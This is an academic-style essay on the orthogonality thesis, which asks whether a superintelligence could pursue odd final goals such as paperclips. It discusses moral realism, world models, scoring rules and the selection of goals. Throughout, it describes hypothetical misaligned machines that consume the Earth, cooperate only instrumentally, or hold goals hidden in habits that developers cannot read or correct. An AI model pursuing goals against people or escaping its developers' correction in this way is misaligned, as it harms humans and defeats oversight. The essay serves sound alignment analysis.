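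Whether the machine would conclude that killing everyone is bad depends on whether it is bad, and on what "bad" means. Häggström says that for an agent that cares only about Go, "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", so killing everyone isn't bad if it doesn't affect the score. This is too hasty, because someone with no interest in cricket can still know that dropping an easy catch is bad fielding, and the machine would likewise know what people mean when they call murder bad. Häggström's better answer is to spell out what "bad" means. If it means "breaks the Ten Commandments" or "lowers the total of pleasure minus suffering", the machine can agree that killing everyone would be bad and do it anyway, because it doesn't care about either.

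Häggström also rejects the distinction on which the objection rests. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he sees all intelligence as instrumental. Even the reasoning that leads the kidnapped machine to give up its goal serves paperclip production. On this view, humans who keep changing their aims in life may just be confused about what they want, rather than showing superior intelligence.

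This doesn't fully answer Müller and Cannon. The ability to judge goals can serve a goal, as when a careers adviser judges other people's goals for a salary. But it might also lead a mind to question its own goals. An adviser who spends years asking clients whether their jobs are worthwhile may start to wonder whether advising is. The risk to a machine's own goal depends on whether there are facts about which goals are worth having, and whether learning them would motivate the machine.

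### If there are moral truths to discover

Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths which don't depend on what anyone thinks. If it is correct, a machine could discover that it is wrong to turn people into paperclips, but it could still do it. For moral realism to prevent this, Häggström says, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn what morality requires, and knowing it would have to make the agent act accordingly. The second condition is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that there is a necessary connection between judging that one ought to do something and being motivated to do it. Häggström calls the combination of moral realism and these two conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out, and says that most of his argument for goal stability would fail if it were true.

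If moral judgements are beliefs, internalism conflicts with Hume's view that beliefs motivate action only with the help of a desire. Someone who believes a bridge is unsafe keeps off it because they also want not to fall. On Hume's view, a machine that believed people matter would act on that belief only if it also wanted to do what matters. Bostrom explains why the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. The machine's desire for paperclips might be strong enough to override any beliefs that motivate by themselves, or the machine might be extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. Its mind might also be so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

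The philosopher Derek Parfit tried to show that some wants are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He isn't confused about the date, and he knows that the agony will be his and that he will mind it when it comes. If his indifference is irrational, caring about nothing except paperclips might be irrational too. Bostrom takes no stand on whether the man is irrational, but replies that he could still be brilliant at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is all that "intelligence" means in the orthogonality thesis.

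Steve Petersen (2016) doubts that the man would plan so well. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, he discusses a version of the case by the philosopher Sharon Street, in which a woman called Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel. To prevent this, she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, and on Tuesday she will know every detail of the plot. She seems more like two people in conflict than one clever person with an odd preference. This is a good reason to think that some odd preferences interfere with planning. But a paperclip maximiser wants paperclips every day, so it doesn't have Hortense's problem.

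### What the survey of philosophers does and doesn't support

Dung examines the strongest form of the moral argument and reports how specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, answered a large 2020 survey of philosophers.

| Question | For | Against | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

Moral realism and internalism are both respectable views, but the argument needs both to be true. If the answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent of these specialists would accept both (0.6535 × 0.4118). The real share is probably lower, because Dung says that moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. The survey also doesn't show how many accept the strong form of internalism. Many philosophers believe only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically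 normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Many also think that other motives can outweigh the moral one.

Dung then argues that even strong internalism wouldn't be reassuring. The standard problem for internalists is the amoralist, who understands moral theory very well, perhaps well enough to teach it, but doesn't care about it. Internalists usually grant that such people could exist, but deny that an amoralist who says "I ought to stop" is making a genuine moral judgement. Similarly, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism implies only that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

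A critic could answer that a mind that can't make genuine moral judgements isn't superintelligent in every domain, but refusing to call it superintelligent wouldn't make it any less powerful.

### Whether learning about the world teaches a mind to care

A different argument concerns how minds develop. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) suggests that learning to respond to ethical features of a situation and learning about everything else may depend on each other. If so, developers couldn't leave out ethical learning without damaging the rest of the machine's intelligence.

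Much of the evidence comes from small children. Babies have to predict the people around them, so they learn to represent what others want and believe. They also have to trust people before they have proof that it is safe, since a baby who waited for proof could not learn from others. In their second year, children try to help a stranger finish a task without being asked or rewarded, and at three or four they resist an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair. Railton thinks this cooperation explains much of what people can do. A two-year-old reportedly solves problems about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age, but humans go on to share languages and build up knowledge over generations.

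Railton also cites research in which psychopaths have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves. In informal polls of students, 70 to 80 per cent said they would trust a roommate less if they learned the roommate had pushed a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five others. Railton takes this as a sign that we judge an act partly by imagining what sort of person would do it, with the same abilities we use to predict what people will do.

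A superintelligence would therefore probably be very good at *understanding* ethics. Dung replies that this is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals but not from skill at moral reasoning.

Railton's evidence is also about creatures who need one another. A superintelligence could run a thousand copies of itself that all want paperclips and have every reason to trust one another. It would then get the benefits of a cooperative community without caring about people. The research on psychopaths may not apply to machines, since a single problem in brain development could harm both conscience and attention. Railton grants that manipulative people can be quite intelligent and successful, though they are better at exploiting a community than at building one.

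Railton's central claim is conditional, and he doesn't say that every possible superintelligence would be moral. He advises letting machines grow up socially, as our partners in learning, and expects superintelligent machines to see that humans are worth more as partners than as servants. This might work well for as long as humans are worth more as partners. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal will stop as soon as something else serves it better.

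### Whether a machine would have to work out what it wants

Petersen starts with the difficulty of defining a paperclip. Do staples count, or clips in a computer simulation, or something 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper? Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so a machine with a goal of any real complexity must learn what its final goal is. Petersen argues that learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about it, and that this reasoning can include ethics.

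This objection faces a difficulty that Petersen calls "Hume's dilemma". If the machine revises its final goal for a reason, that reason supplies a standard the old goal failed to meet, and the standard looks like the machine's real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Häggström makes the same point in reply to Lindenfors. Petersen replies that a mind can try to make its aims and beliefs cohere without treating any of them as beyond revision, and that coherence is too formal a standard to count as a goal itself.

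Petersen then argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Because software can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a descendant that carries on its project. The machine should also consider the goals of its predecessors, including its human designers, who obviously wanted paperclips for holding paper. The designers' goals, in turn, are not sharply separate from other people's. Petersen concludes that a machine that tried to make all these goals fit together would be doing something very like ethics, and would be extremely good at it.

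The step back to the designers is hard to accept. A baker's daughter can know exactly why her parents built up the shop and how much they hoped she would take it over, and still become a geologist without contradicting herself. Unlike a copy of the machine, which shares its aims, the designers only caused them. Coherence also doesn't favour sensible answers to the questions about staples. The rule "count anything of this shape, however small" is as consistent as "count only what can hold paper". Petersen acknowledges a similar worry about the whole approach, that a Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent.

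Petersen gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. The argument would not apply if engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the permitted range of sizes, and if so simple a goal could drive a superintelligence. The machine would then have nothing to work out about its goal, and "we would still be in serious trouble".

### What a critic has to show

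To show that a superintelligence would drop an odd goal because the goal isn't worth pursuing, a critic needs all of these premises:

1. *Some goals really are better than others, whatever anyone happens to want.* Most metaethicists lean towards moral realism, but about a quarter lean against it.
2. *A superintelligence would find this out.* This is the least contested premise if the first is true. Dung says that scepticism about moral knowledge plays only a minor role in current debates.
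3. *It would apply what it found to its own final goal, and do so in time.* Häggström leaves open how often it would reflect on that goal. A machine that first asks whether paperclips matter after it has used up the Earth has asked too late.
4. *Seeing that the goal was worthless would give it a motive to change.* Metaethicists are almost evenly divided about internalism, and Dung's point about amoralists casts doubt on whether internalism would be enough.
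5. *This motive would be stronger than its desire for paperclips.* Many internalists allow that a moral motive can lose.

If someone gave each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance that all five hold would be about 33 per cent (0.8^5). That would be a reason to worry less, but not to stop worrying. To weaken the likelihood claim, the premises need to hold only for most of the superintelligences that people build, not for every possible one.

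Even then, the better goal might not be better for us. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about what would follow if morality required maximizing pleasure. A machine that obeyed this morality would have reason to turn all available matter, including us, into whatever structure feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe is used to maximize pleasure and humanity keeps the Milky Way.

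A critic could challenge the orthogonality thesis without relying on moral philosophy. Dung says the critic would have to show that a mind can't have or learn certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular final goals. Railton comes closest to arguing for this, but the evidence from children and psychopaths doesn't establish it. Whether the claim is true depends on how a mind's knowledge is connected to what it does.

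## Whether a mind's picture of the world can be separated from its choice of actions

Knowledge and goals are completely separate in an agent that chooses as the walker with the umbrella did, by taking the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, if A) × U(o)

The world model supplies every probability P and the utility function supplies every utility U, so an engineer could replace either one without changing the other. If all minds worked like this, an excellent world model could be paired with any goal, and it would follow almost immediately that a superintelligence could have odd motivations. Real minds and machines don't separate the two so cleanly, and people disagree about whether this matters to the argument.

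### One world model and two goals

MIRI's reply to Cegłowski describes an agent choosing between writing poetry and building a paperclip factory. Suppose its world model gives the factory a 0.8 chance of producing a million paperclips and otherwise none, and gives poetry a 0.5 chance of producing one good poem.

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected good poems |
|---|---|---|
| Build a factory | 0.8 × 1,000,000 = 800,000 | 0 |
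| Write poetry | 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

Two machines can agree on every forecast and still choose different actions because their utility functions differ. A machine whose utility function counts paperclips will build a paperclip factory, while one whose utility function counts good poems will write poetry. Discussion wouldn't lead them to the same choice, because neither has information that the other lacks.

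Now suppose both machines learn that the council will probably refuse permission for the factory, so its chance of success falls to 0.1. They also learn of a supplier with a 0.9 chance of delivering 500,000 paperclips. The factory is now worth 100,000 expected paperclips and the supplier 450,000, so the paperclip machine abandons the factory and calls the supplier, though its goal hasn't changed. The poetry machine has the same information and keeps writing.

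Someone who could see only the machines' actions might find it hard to tell a change of belief from a change of goal. Suppose a third machine values one good poem as much as a million paperclips. After the bad news about the factory, it writes poetry, which is worth 500,000 paperclips to it. A fourth machine hasn't heard the news, but it values a poem as much as two million paperclips, so it also prefers poetry (1,000,000) to the factory (800,000). The third machine writes poems because it is pessimistic about the factory, and the fourth because it cares more about poetry. An observer would have to watch them make other choices to tell them apart.

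### Why predictions converge and destinations don't

Yudkowsky and Soares think that any mind that works well can be divided roughly into a picture of the world and a way of choosing actions. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their book, they split the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards some outcomes rather than others. They write that "Accuracy converges; steering does not," meaning that minds that predict well tend to make similar predictions but can still steer towards different outcomes.

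The argument starts with how to score predictions. Suppose a developer rewards an AI according to the number it gave to whatever happened. The AI will learn to give every possibility a huge number. If the developer then makes the numbers add up to 100 per cent, the AI will put everything on the most likely outcome. For example, if there is an 80 per cent chance that the sky will be blue, an AI that puts 100 per cent on blue scores 0.8 on average, while one that gives the true odds of 80 per cent blue and 20 per cent grey scores only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

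The solution is to reward the AI according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. These scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. With the same sky, the average scores are:

| Forecast for a blue sky | Average score |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent | −0.59 |
| 80 per cent | −0.50 |
| 95 per cent | −0.64 |
| 100 per cent | minus infinity |

The honest forecast now does best. With logarithms, the total score is also the same whether the AI treats the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. If it gives a blue sky a probability of 0.8, and dry ground 0.5 when the sky is blue, it gives "blue and dry" 0.4, and ln 0.4 = ln 0.8 + ln 0.5. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, no other rule that rewards honesty has this property, and developers train AI systems this way. Minds that start with the same information and keep getting better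 at prediction will tend to agree, because they all check their forecasts against the same world.

Steering has no equivalent rule. In one of their examples, Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes. If a pineapple pizza arrives, Bob has steered well and Alice has made a mistake, but we can't know that without knowing what they wanted. Developers can often correct an AI's bad predictions by giving it more data and computing power. This also makes the AI better at achieving its goals, but it doesn't make those goals any better for people.

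The scoring rule rewards honest answers but doesn't determine which questions a mind tries to answer. Zhu describes a related problem with AI systems that predict their own compressed summaries of what they observe. Such a system can predict perfectly by giving everything the same summary, which is useless for making decisions. Two people can also predict equally well but know very different things. After walking down the same street, a botanist may know which plants will flower next, and an estate agent may know which houses will sell. Predictions therefore converge only on questions that both minds try to answer. Two superintelligences with very different goals would still share many of these questions, since almost any large project depends on energy, materials and what people will do.

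### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves open

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between gambles and meets four conditions:

- *Completeness.* Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
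- *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it finds exactly as good as B.
- *Independence.* If it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when there is, say, a 70 per cent chance that it will get some third thing whichever it picks.

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Its choices also determine the utility function, apart from the zero point and the size of the unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

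Breaking the conditions can be expensive. Suppose a customer in a café prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay 10p to swap any drink for one they like better. Starting with juice, they pay for coffee, then tea, then juice again, spending 30p to get back the drink they started with.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes to show what can go wrong when a mind mixes its beliefs with its goals. A fox jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and decides they were probably sour. Suppose a rabbit that can jump higher then offers to fetch the grapes for a tiny fee and the fox proudly refuses. If the fox wanted the grapes, he should have paid the rabbit, and if he didn't, he shouldn't have wasted energy jumping. He would have done better to keep his opinion of the grapes separate from his failure to reach them.

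The fable is a good argument against letting pride change one's beliefs, but it doesn't show that an efficient mind must have one part for beliefs and another for goals. The theorem is about patterns of choice, and very different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives an example in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018). Two programs play noughts and crosses identically, but one works out where each move could lead and chooses the best, while the other looks up every position in a giant table of moves. If someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program plays just as well, while the second keeps making the old moves and loses to any moderately competent player.

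Someone who had watched only ordinary games could describe both programs with the same utility function. But only the first contains anything like a goal that a person could change without changing the rest of the program.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given, so their theorem doesn't show that an agent has beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices. But Richens and colleagues point out that Savage's theorem doesn't establish that the agent has learned anything about the world. It may be possible to fit a world model and a utility function to a program that acts at random.

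The theorem does support the possibility claim in one way, because a preference for more paperclips can meet all four conditions. A mind wouldn't have to give up an odd goal to be consistent.

### Good prediction needs planning

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that making good predictions can require steering. A physicist who wants to predict how a material behaves may have to design an experiment, start building the apparatus, discover that it needs stronger magnets and change the plan. Even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that real AI systems have neatly separate modules for prediction and steering, and they conclude that we can't make a superintelligence trustworthy by building one that only predicts.

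*On the universal definition of intelligence* defines intelligence as the ability both to predict accurately and to benefit from those predictions, because prediction alone doesn't explain what an intelligent system does.

The fact that a good predictor has to be able to plan doesn't imply that it must have any particular final goal, though a critic could take it as proof that knowledge and action can't be separated. Steering requires both a destination and the skill to get there, and prediction requires only the skill. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to learning to drive, since an instructor can teach someone without knowing where they will want to go. A machine that wants to cure malaria and a machine that wants paperclips both need to notice when their magnets are too weak.

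### Plans and habits in real machines

Engineers know of one important case in which the separation is exact. Zhu describes the "separation principle" in control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping systems on course. Imagine a ship's autopilot that gets unreliable readings of the ship's position. Suppose the ship responds to its rudder in a simple, proportional way, the errors in the readings follow a bell curve, and the cost of being off course grows with the square of the distance. The best possible autopilot then has two parts. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy readings, estimates how far off course the ship is. A separate rule then sets the rudder:

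rudder = −K × estimated distance off course

If K is half a degree per metre and the ship seems to be 10 metres too far to the right, the autopilot turns the rudder 5 degrees to the left. An owner who cares more about saving fuel and less about staying exactly on course needs a different K but the same filter.

Most problems are less tidy, but in theory an agent can still choose as well as possible if it knows the probability of every possible state of the world. It can work out those probabilities without considering its goals. In practice, the world has far too many possible states to work out all their probabilities, so designers have to take shortcuts.

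One approach is to plan with a learned world model. The system tries out sequences of actions inside the model and finds the one that ends closest to its goal. It then takes only the first action, looks at what happened and plans again. An operator can give it a new goal without changing what it knows. In *PWM*, Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues (2025) use a similar separation in training. They first train a world model on recorded data, then use it to train policies for controlling different bodies in different tasks.

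Yann LeCun has proposed keeping the parts separate in a much more general machine. Richens and colleagues cite his 2022 design as an example of explicitly building in a world model. Its modules include a world model that predicts what will happen, a cost module that scores how bad each predicted situation is, and an actor that looks for the actions with the lowest total cost. Designers fix one part of the cost module in advance, while another part, the critic, learns to estimate future costs.

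This is close to the textbook agent, but even here the goal would affect other parts of the system. Suppose LeCun's machine had always had the goal of making paperclips, and someone rewrote the fixed part of its cost module to favour poems. The world model would still be useful, but the critic would have learned to predict good results from a warehouse full of steel wire. The actor can also learn quick responses so that it doesn't have to plan every move, and those would still be suited to making paperclips.

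Developers can also train a policy directly, without giving it a separate world model or goal. Some policies learn by copying human demonstrations, and others by trial and error, with rewards for success. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge explains that after training, a policy that learned from rewards repeats and extends the kinds of behaviour that earned reward in the past, rather than aiming at reward itself. Similarly, a person who sets off for the shops on a Saturday might end up halfway to the office out of weekday habit.

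Changing the goal of such a system is much harder, because the goal may be spread across thousands of learned responses rather than written down in one place. Developers can reduce this problem by including the task as an input during training, as they do with robots that follow spoken instructions. Such a robot can switch between tasks like those it practised, but it may do badly at a very different one.

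Most systems that plan also use habits. Millidge gives the example of AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go. It had learned to recognise promising moves and strong positions, and it used this to guide its search when planning. People also combine the two, acting mostly out of habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and planning when it is new and important enough. A superintelligence would probably combine them too, so we should expect some of its goals to be built into its habits.

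### What a flexible agent has to know

Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent needs a picture of the world to achieve a wide enough range of goals, even if it acts entirely through habits. Their proof covers agents that take a goal as an input and succeed almost as often as the best possible agent would, including at goals with many steps. They show that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out how its environment behaves.

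The researchers offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a door sometimes opens when the agent pushes it. They ask the agent to push it 100 times and bring about one of two results, either "the door opens at most r times" or "the door opens more than r times". The agent's first action shows which result it is going for. If the door opens 30 per cent of the time, a good agent will choose "more than r" when r is 20 and "at most r" when r is 40, switching at around 30. By raising r and watching for the switch, the researchers can learn the probability that the door will open, even if the agent has no way to state that probability.

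The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. If P is the true probability, n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far it may fall short of the best possible success rate, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent handles goals with 101 steps and succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.1), the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.07 for a door that opens half the time. With 1,001 steps, this limit falls to about 0.02. The agent may know much less about rare events. If the door opens only 1 per cent of the time, the limit with 101 steps is 0.015, larger than the probability itself.

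Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 possible actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the world's behaviour with a low average error. However, an agent whose goals concern only what happens immediately after its next action can act perfectly without containing any recoverable world model.

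The original proof assumed that the agent could see everything relevant and never acted at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions. For agents that act partly at random, the result requires that they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. The paper also showed that the agent needs to be capable of far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

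These results imply that any superintelligence able to carry out long and varied plans would contain a good picture of its world, even if its designers hadn't given it one. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have proved only that the machine contains this information. The results don't imply that the picture sits in a separate part of the machine, or that the machine uses it when planning.

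A world model and a goal are enough to work out what to do, which is ordinary planning. A world model and an agent's behavior are often enough to work out its goal, though this may require watching the agent in several environments. Richens and colleagues add the remaining case, in which the goal and the agent's behavior are enough to work out its world model. So an agent's world model and its goal are still different pieces of information, even when they are tangled together in a single network.

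### Machines that learn to predict before they learn to act

Language models spend most of their early training predicting the next piece of text. As Zhu points out, that text describes many events, actions and consequences, so a model can learn a lot about how the world works without being trained to act. Researchers found evidence of this in a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model had developed an internal representation of the board.

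The same kind of training can also teach a model to act. Suppose a record contains a task, followed by what an agent saw, what it did and what it saw next. A model that learns to continue such records has to predict both actions and their results. It works as a policy when it predicts an action and as a world model when it predicts a result, so one network can do both jobs.

Zhu describes robots in which prediction and the choice of actions are even harder to separate. One system learned two tasks at once, predicting future video and choosing actions. When its developers let it choose actions without first predicting the video, it did about as well as systems that predicted both. Learning to predict had apparently improved the system's understanding in ways that its policy could use directly.

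Language models use mostly the same machinery to represent the world and to choose actions, but they learn to do these things largely at different stages of training. Most of what a model knows about steel, law and human nature comes from predicting text, before developers train it to behave as a particular kind of assistant. The same knowledge could help it tutor schoolchildren or defraud pensioners. If knowledge of the world required one particular final goal, it would be hard to explain how a model could learn so much before being trained as an assistant.

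This evidence has limits. Zhu warns that ordinary language training, which teaches a model to predict plausible text, doesn't guarantee that it can predict what will happen when it does something new. Developers improve this second ability with further training in which the model acts and sees the results, but by then the model has tasks to pursue. The text is also full of human aims. A commenter on one of Millidge's posts suggests that such models are good at pursuing any goal a human might plausibly have. That range is very wide, but it may not include every odd goal.

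### Goals affect what a mind learns

The most direct argument against separation is that goals influence which facts a mind discovers. A person who wants to sail round the world will learn about winds and knots, and may never find out how a sewing machine works. Heylighen makes a more general version of this point when he claims that a mind uses its values to recognize what is relevant.

The same thing happens in AI systems that learn a world model by acting. *JEDI* (2025), a paper on one such system, describes the world model and the agent as a tightly coupled feedback loop. Practising inside the world model changes how the agent behaves in the real environment. That behaviour determines what new data the world model is trained on, so the model won't improve on parts of the environment the agent never visits.

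Some designers build agents that keep only the information that matters for decisions. In Zhu's terms, a compressed picture of the world is good enough for control if an agent using it can do as well as one with access to everything it has observed. Which details an agent can discard depends on its goals, so a delivery robot can ignore the colour of front doors but a robot that paints doors can't.

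So a mind's goals affect what it knows, and in this sense the two aren't independent. This doesn't rule out a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. As Arbital points out, it would have as much reason as anyone to do good science. It might know less about poetry than a poet, but that wouldn't stop it from making paperclips. An odd goal is more of a handicap if it is also narrow. For example, a machine that wanted only to keep one particular pebble dry might stop learning once it had found a good box.

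Goals can also distort what a mind believes. A salesman who sincerely thinks his cars are reliable may sell more of them than one who knows better, so a company that promotes its best salesmen may promote the deluded ones. Evolution and AI training could likewise favour beliefs because they are useful, not because they are true. But false beliefs are useful mainly when they affect how others treat the believer, or when mistakes do little harm. The salesman still needs to be right about his prices and how to get to work. A machine that convinced itself that weak steel was strong would make fewer paperclips, because its factory would collapse. Selection can therefore produce minds with useful false beliefs, but it also removes many of the errors that would stop them achieving their goals.

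### Preferences written as predictions

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference seems to remove the distinction between beliefs and goals. In this theory, an agent acts to make its predictions come true. For example, a person's body "expects" a temperature of about 37 degrees, so when they get cold, they put on a jumper to return to that temperature. There is no separate utility function, because the preference for being warm takes the form of a prediction.

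Zhu shows how a goal can move into a prediction even in ordinary machine learning. Suppose someone tells a robot to make tea. The robot could choose an action, such as pressing the switch on the kettle, and then predict that the water will get hot. It could also start by predicting hot water and then work out which action would lead to it. The probabilities multiply to the same result either way:

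P(action) × P(result, given action) = P(result) × P(action, given result)

All of these probabilities also depend on the task and on what has happened so far. In the second method, the robot predicts hot water only because someone has asked it for tea, so its forecast already contains its goal.

But active inference needs two kinds of prediction, and they have different jobs. One gives the outcomes that a plan would probably lead to, and the other gives the outcomes that the agent prefers. Apart from a bonus for plans that would teach the agent something, it scores a plan like this:

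score(A) = Σ P(o, if A) × ln P*(o)

Here P* is the preferred distribution. This is the textbook formula with ln P*(o) in place of U(o). Suppose a machine's P* assigns probability 0.9 to a warehouse full of paperclips and 0.1 to an empty one. Building a factory has a 0.8 chance of filling the warehouse, so it scores 0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.1, or about −0.54. Writing poetry leaves the warehouse empty and scores ln 0.1, about −2.30, so the machine builds the factory.

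If the machine confused the two kinds of prediction, it would predict that the warehouse would probably be full whatever it did, and it would have no reason to build anything. So although active inference gives goals and beliefs the same mathematical form, an agent that uses it still has to distinguish the outcomes it prefers from what will happen if it does nothing. In living things, the preferred outcomes are usually ones that keep the organism alive, but an engineer could put different outcomes in P*.

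### The cost of a goal that can be changed

Millidge allows that goals and knowledge could be separate, but argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) that keeping them separate takes a lot of resources. A fully separable agent has a world model, a planner and a reward function, and its designers can replace any of them without affecting the rest. Such an agent must plan each action from scratch, which takes a lot of computing power. It must also keep information that is irrelevant to its present goal, in case its goal changes.

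A taxi driver and a bus driver face the same trade-off. The taxi driver has to learn the whole city because the next passenger might want to go anywhere. The bus driver can learn one route, and will soon drive it better and with less effort than the taxi driver. But if the company moves the bus driver to another route, much of that practice will be wasted. Millidge expects AI systems, like people, to fall at various points between these extremes, depending on their purpose and the available computing power.

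Several commenters objected that the orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. In a fuller version of *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, where someone could build an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. Millidge's argument is only about the second kind.

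To show that a superintelligence could have odd motivations, it is enough to show that one could be built with a single odd goal. A machine built from the start to make paperclips wouldn't need the ability to adopt other goals. It could build its goal into its habits, drop information that would never affect paperclip production, and perhaps use fewer resources than a machine that had to be ready for any goal.

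But a superintelligence can't be much like a bus driver. To make paperclips on a large scale, it might have to win a lawsuit, design a furnace and calm an angry mayor. Its final goal would stay the same, but it would need to pursue a huge variety of instrumental goals, including many that nobody could have prepared it for. It would have to take on much of the burden that Millidge describes just to be good at what it does.

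### How much separation the possibility claim needs

People use "separate" for several different things, and the possibility claim needs only one of them.

| What someone might mean by "separate" | Does the possibility claim need it? |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and goals are in different parts of the machine | No. One network could hold both |
| Someone can change the goal while the machine is running | No. One fixed, odd goal is enough |
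| The goal has no effect on what the machine learns | No, as long as the machine still learns enough to plan brilliantly |
| A mind can predict and plan brilliantly without having a humane final goal | Yes |

Most of the case against separation concerns the first three rows. Trained policies mix goals with habits, world models reflect what an agent has been trying to do, and keeping goals replaceable takes a lot of resources. All of this can be true of a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and that is extremely good at making them. To refute the possibility claim, a critic has to show that an odd final goal would always seriously damage a mind's ability to learn or plan.

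The variety of instrumental goals makes it hard to show that a mind's picture of the world can't be separated from its choice of actions. A superintelligence must be able to plan for goals that would be pointless in themselves, such as moving ten thousand empty boxes from one warehouse to another to mislead a competitor. Its reasoning about how to move the boxes doesn't depend on why it wants them moved. If it can plan well for almost any instrumental goal, it is hard to see why it would plan badly when its final goal was to make paperclips.

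A critic could answer that a final goal also has to keep a mind learning, often for years before the learning becomes useful. Humans keep learning partly because they enjoy finding things out. A machine that cared only about paperclips might never become clever enough to see how useful physics would be. This may be an obstacle for a machine that starts with its odd goal and learns everything by pursuing it. But developers already train systems to predict first and pursue goals later, so a machine could acquire its odd goal after learning most of what it needed.

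Nobody has built a superintelligence, and the theorems and experiments about world models concern much simpler agents. They don't rule out some unknown connection between high intelligence and humane goals. But the known connections between knowledge and action don't favour humane goals over odd ones, so they give us little reason to doubt the possibility claim.

They matter more when people try to build such machines. If a machine's goal were written in one place, its developers could read and correct it. When the goal is spread through a network's habits, the developers may not know what it is, and changing some habits may leave others unchanged.

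## Whether capable AI systems are likely to have odd goals

If developers can't find a machine's goal written down in one place, they have to predict it from how the machine came about. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, does this by asking which goals would survive if many capable machines competed. It accepts the possibility claim and agrees that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. It objects only to the idea that a self-improving machine would stay devoted to a trivial goal it happened to pick up in training.

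### Whether competition favours some goals

The argument goes like this:

1. In a complicated world full of rivals, the machines that last will be the ones that are best at learning, planning and keeping their options open.
2. A machine that values intelligence for its own sake pursues these things directly.
3. A paperclip maximiser pursues them only as a means, and it has extra work to do. It must keep track of what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and resist any change to its motives that would make it more competitive.
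4. So machines that value intelligence for its own sake will tend to win.

The author infers, partly from the example of humans, that goals broaden as intelligence grows. Evolution gave our ancestors a desire for status and an urge to explore the next valley, and their descendants build rockets and sometimes pursue chess even when it ruins their lives. The author finds it strange to expect a superintelligence to be as rigid in its goals as a bacterium looking for sugar.

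Even if a paperclip maximiser has a handicap, how much it matters depends on the size of the handicap. Suppose all the machines grow by reinvesting what they have, but in each round the handicap leaves the paperclip maximisers with 1 per cent less than they would otherwise have had. After 5 rounds they have 95 per cent as much as their rivals, after 100 rounds 37 per cent, and after 500 less than 1 per cent. The handicap decides the outcome if the competition goes on forever, but people alive today have more reason to care about the first few rounds, when the paperclip maximisers are almost as strong as their rivals.

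The handicap could also be close to zero, given Arbital's point that a paperclip maximiser has as much reason as anyone to do good science. The author expects this reply, and answers that doing science "for now" doesn't show that the motive behind it would survive reflection and surprises. That's true, but it leaves open whether the motive would survive.

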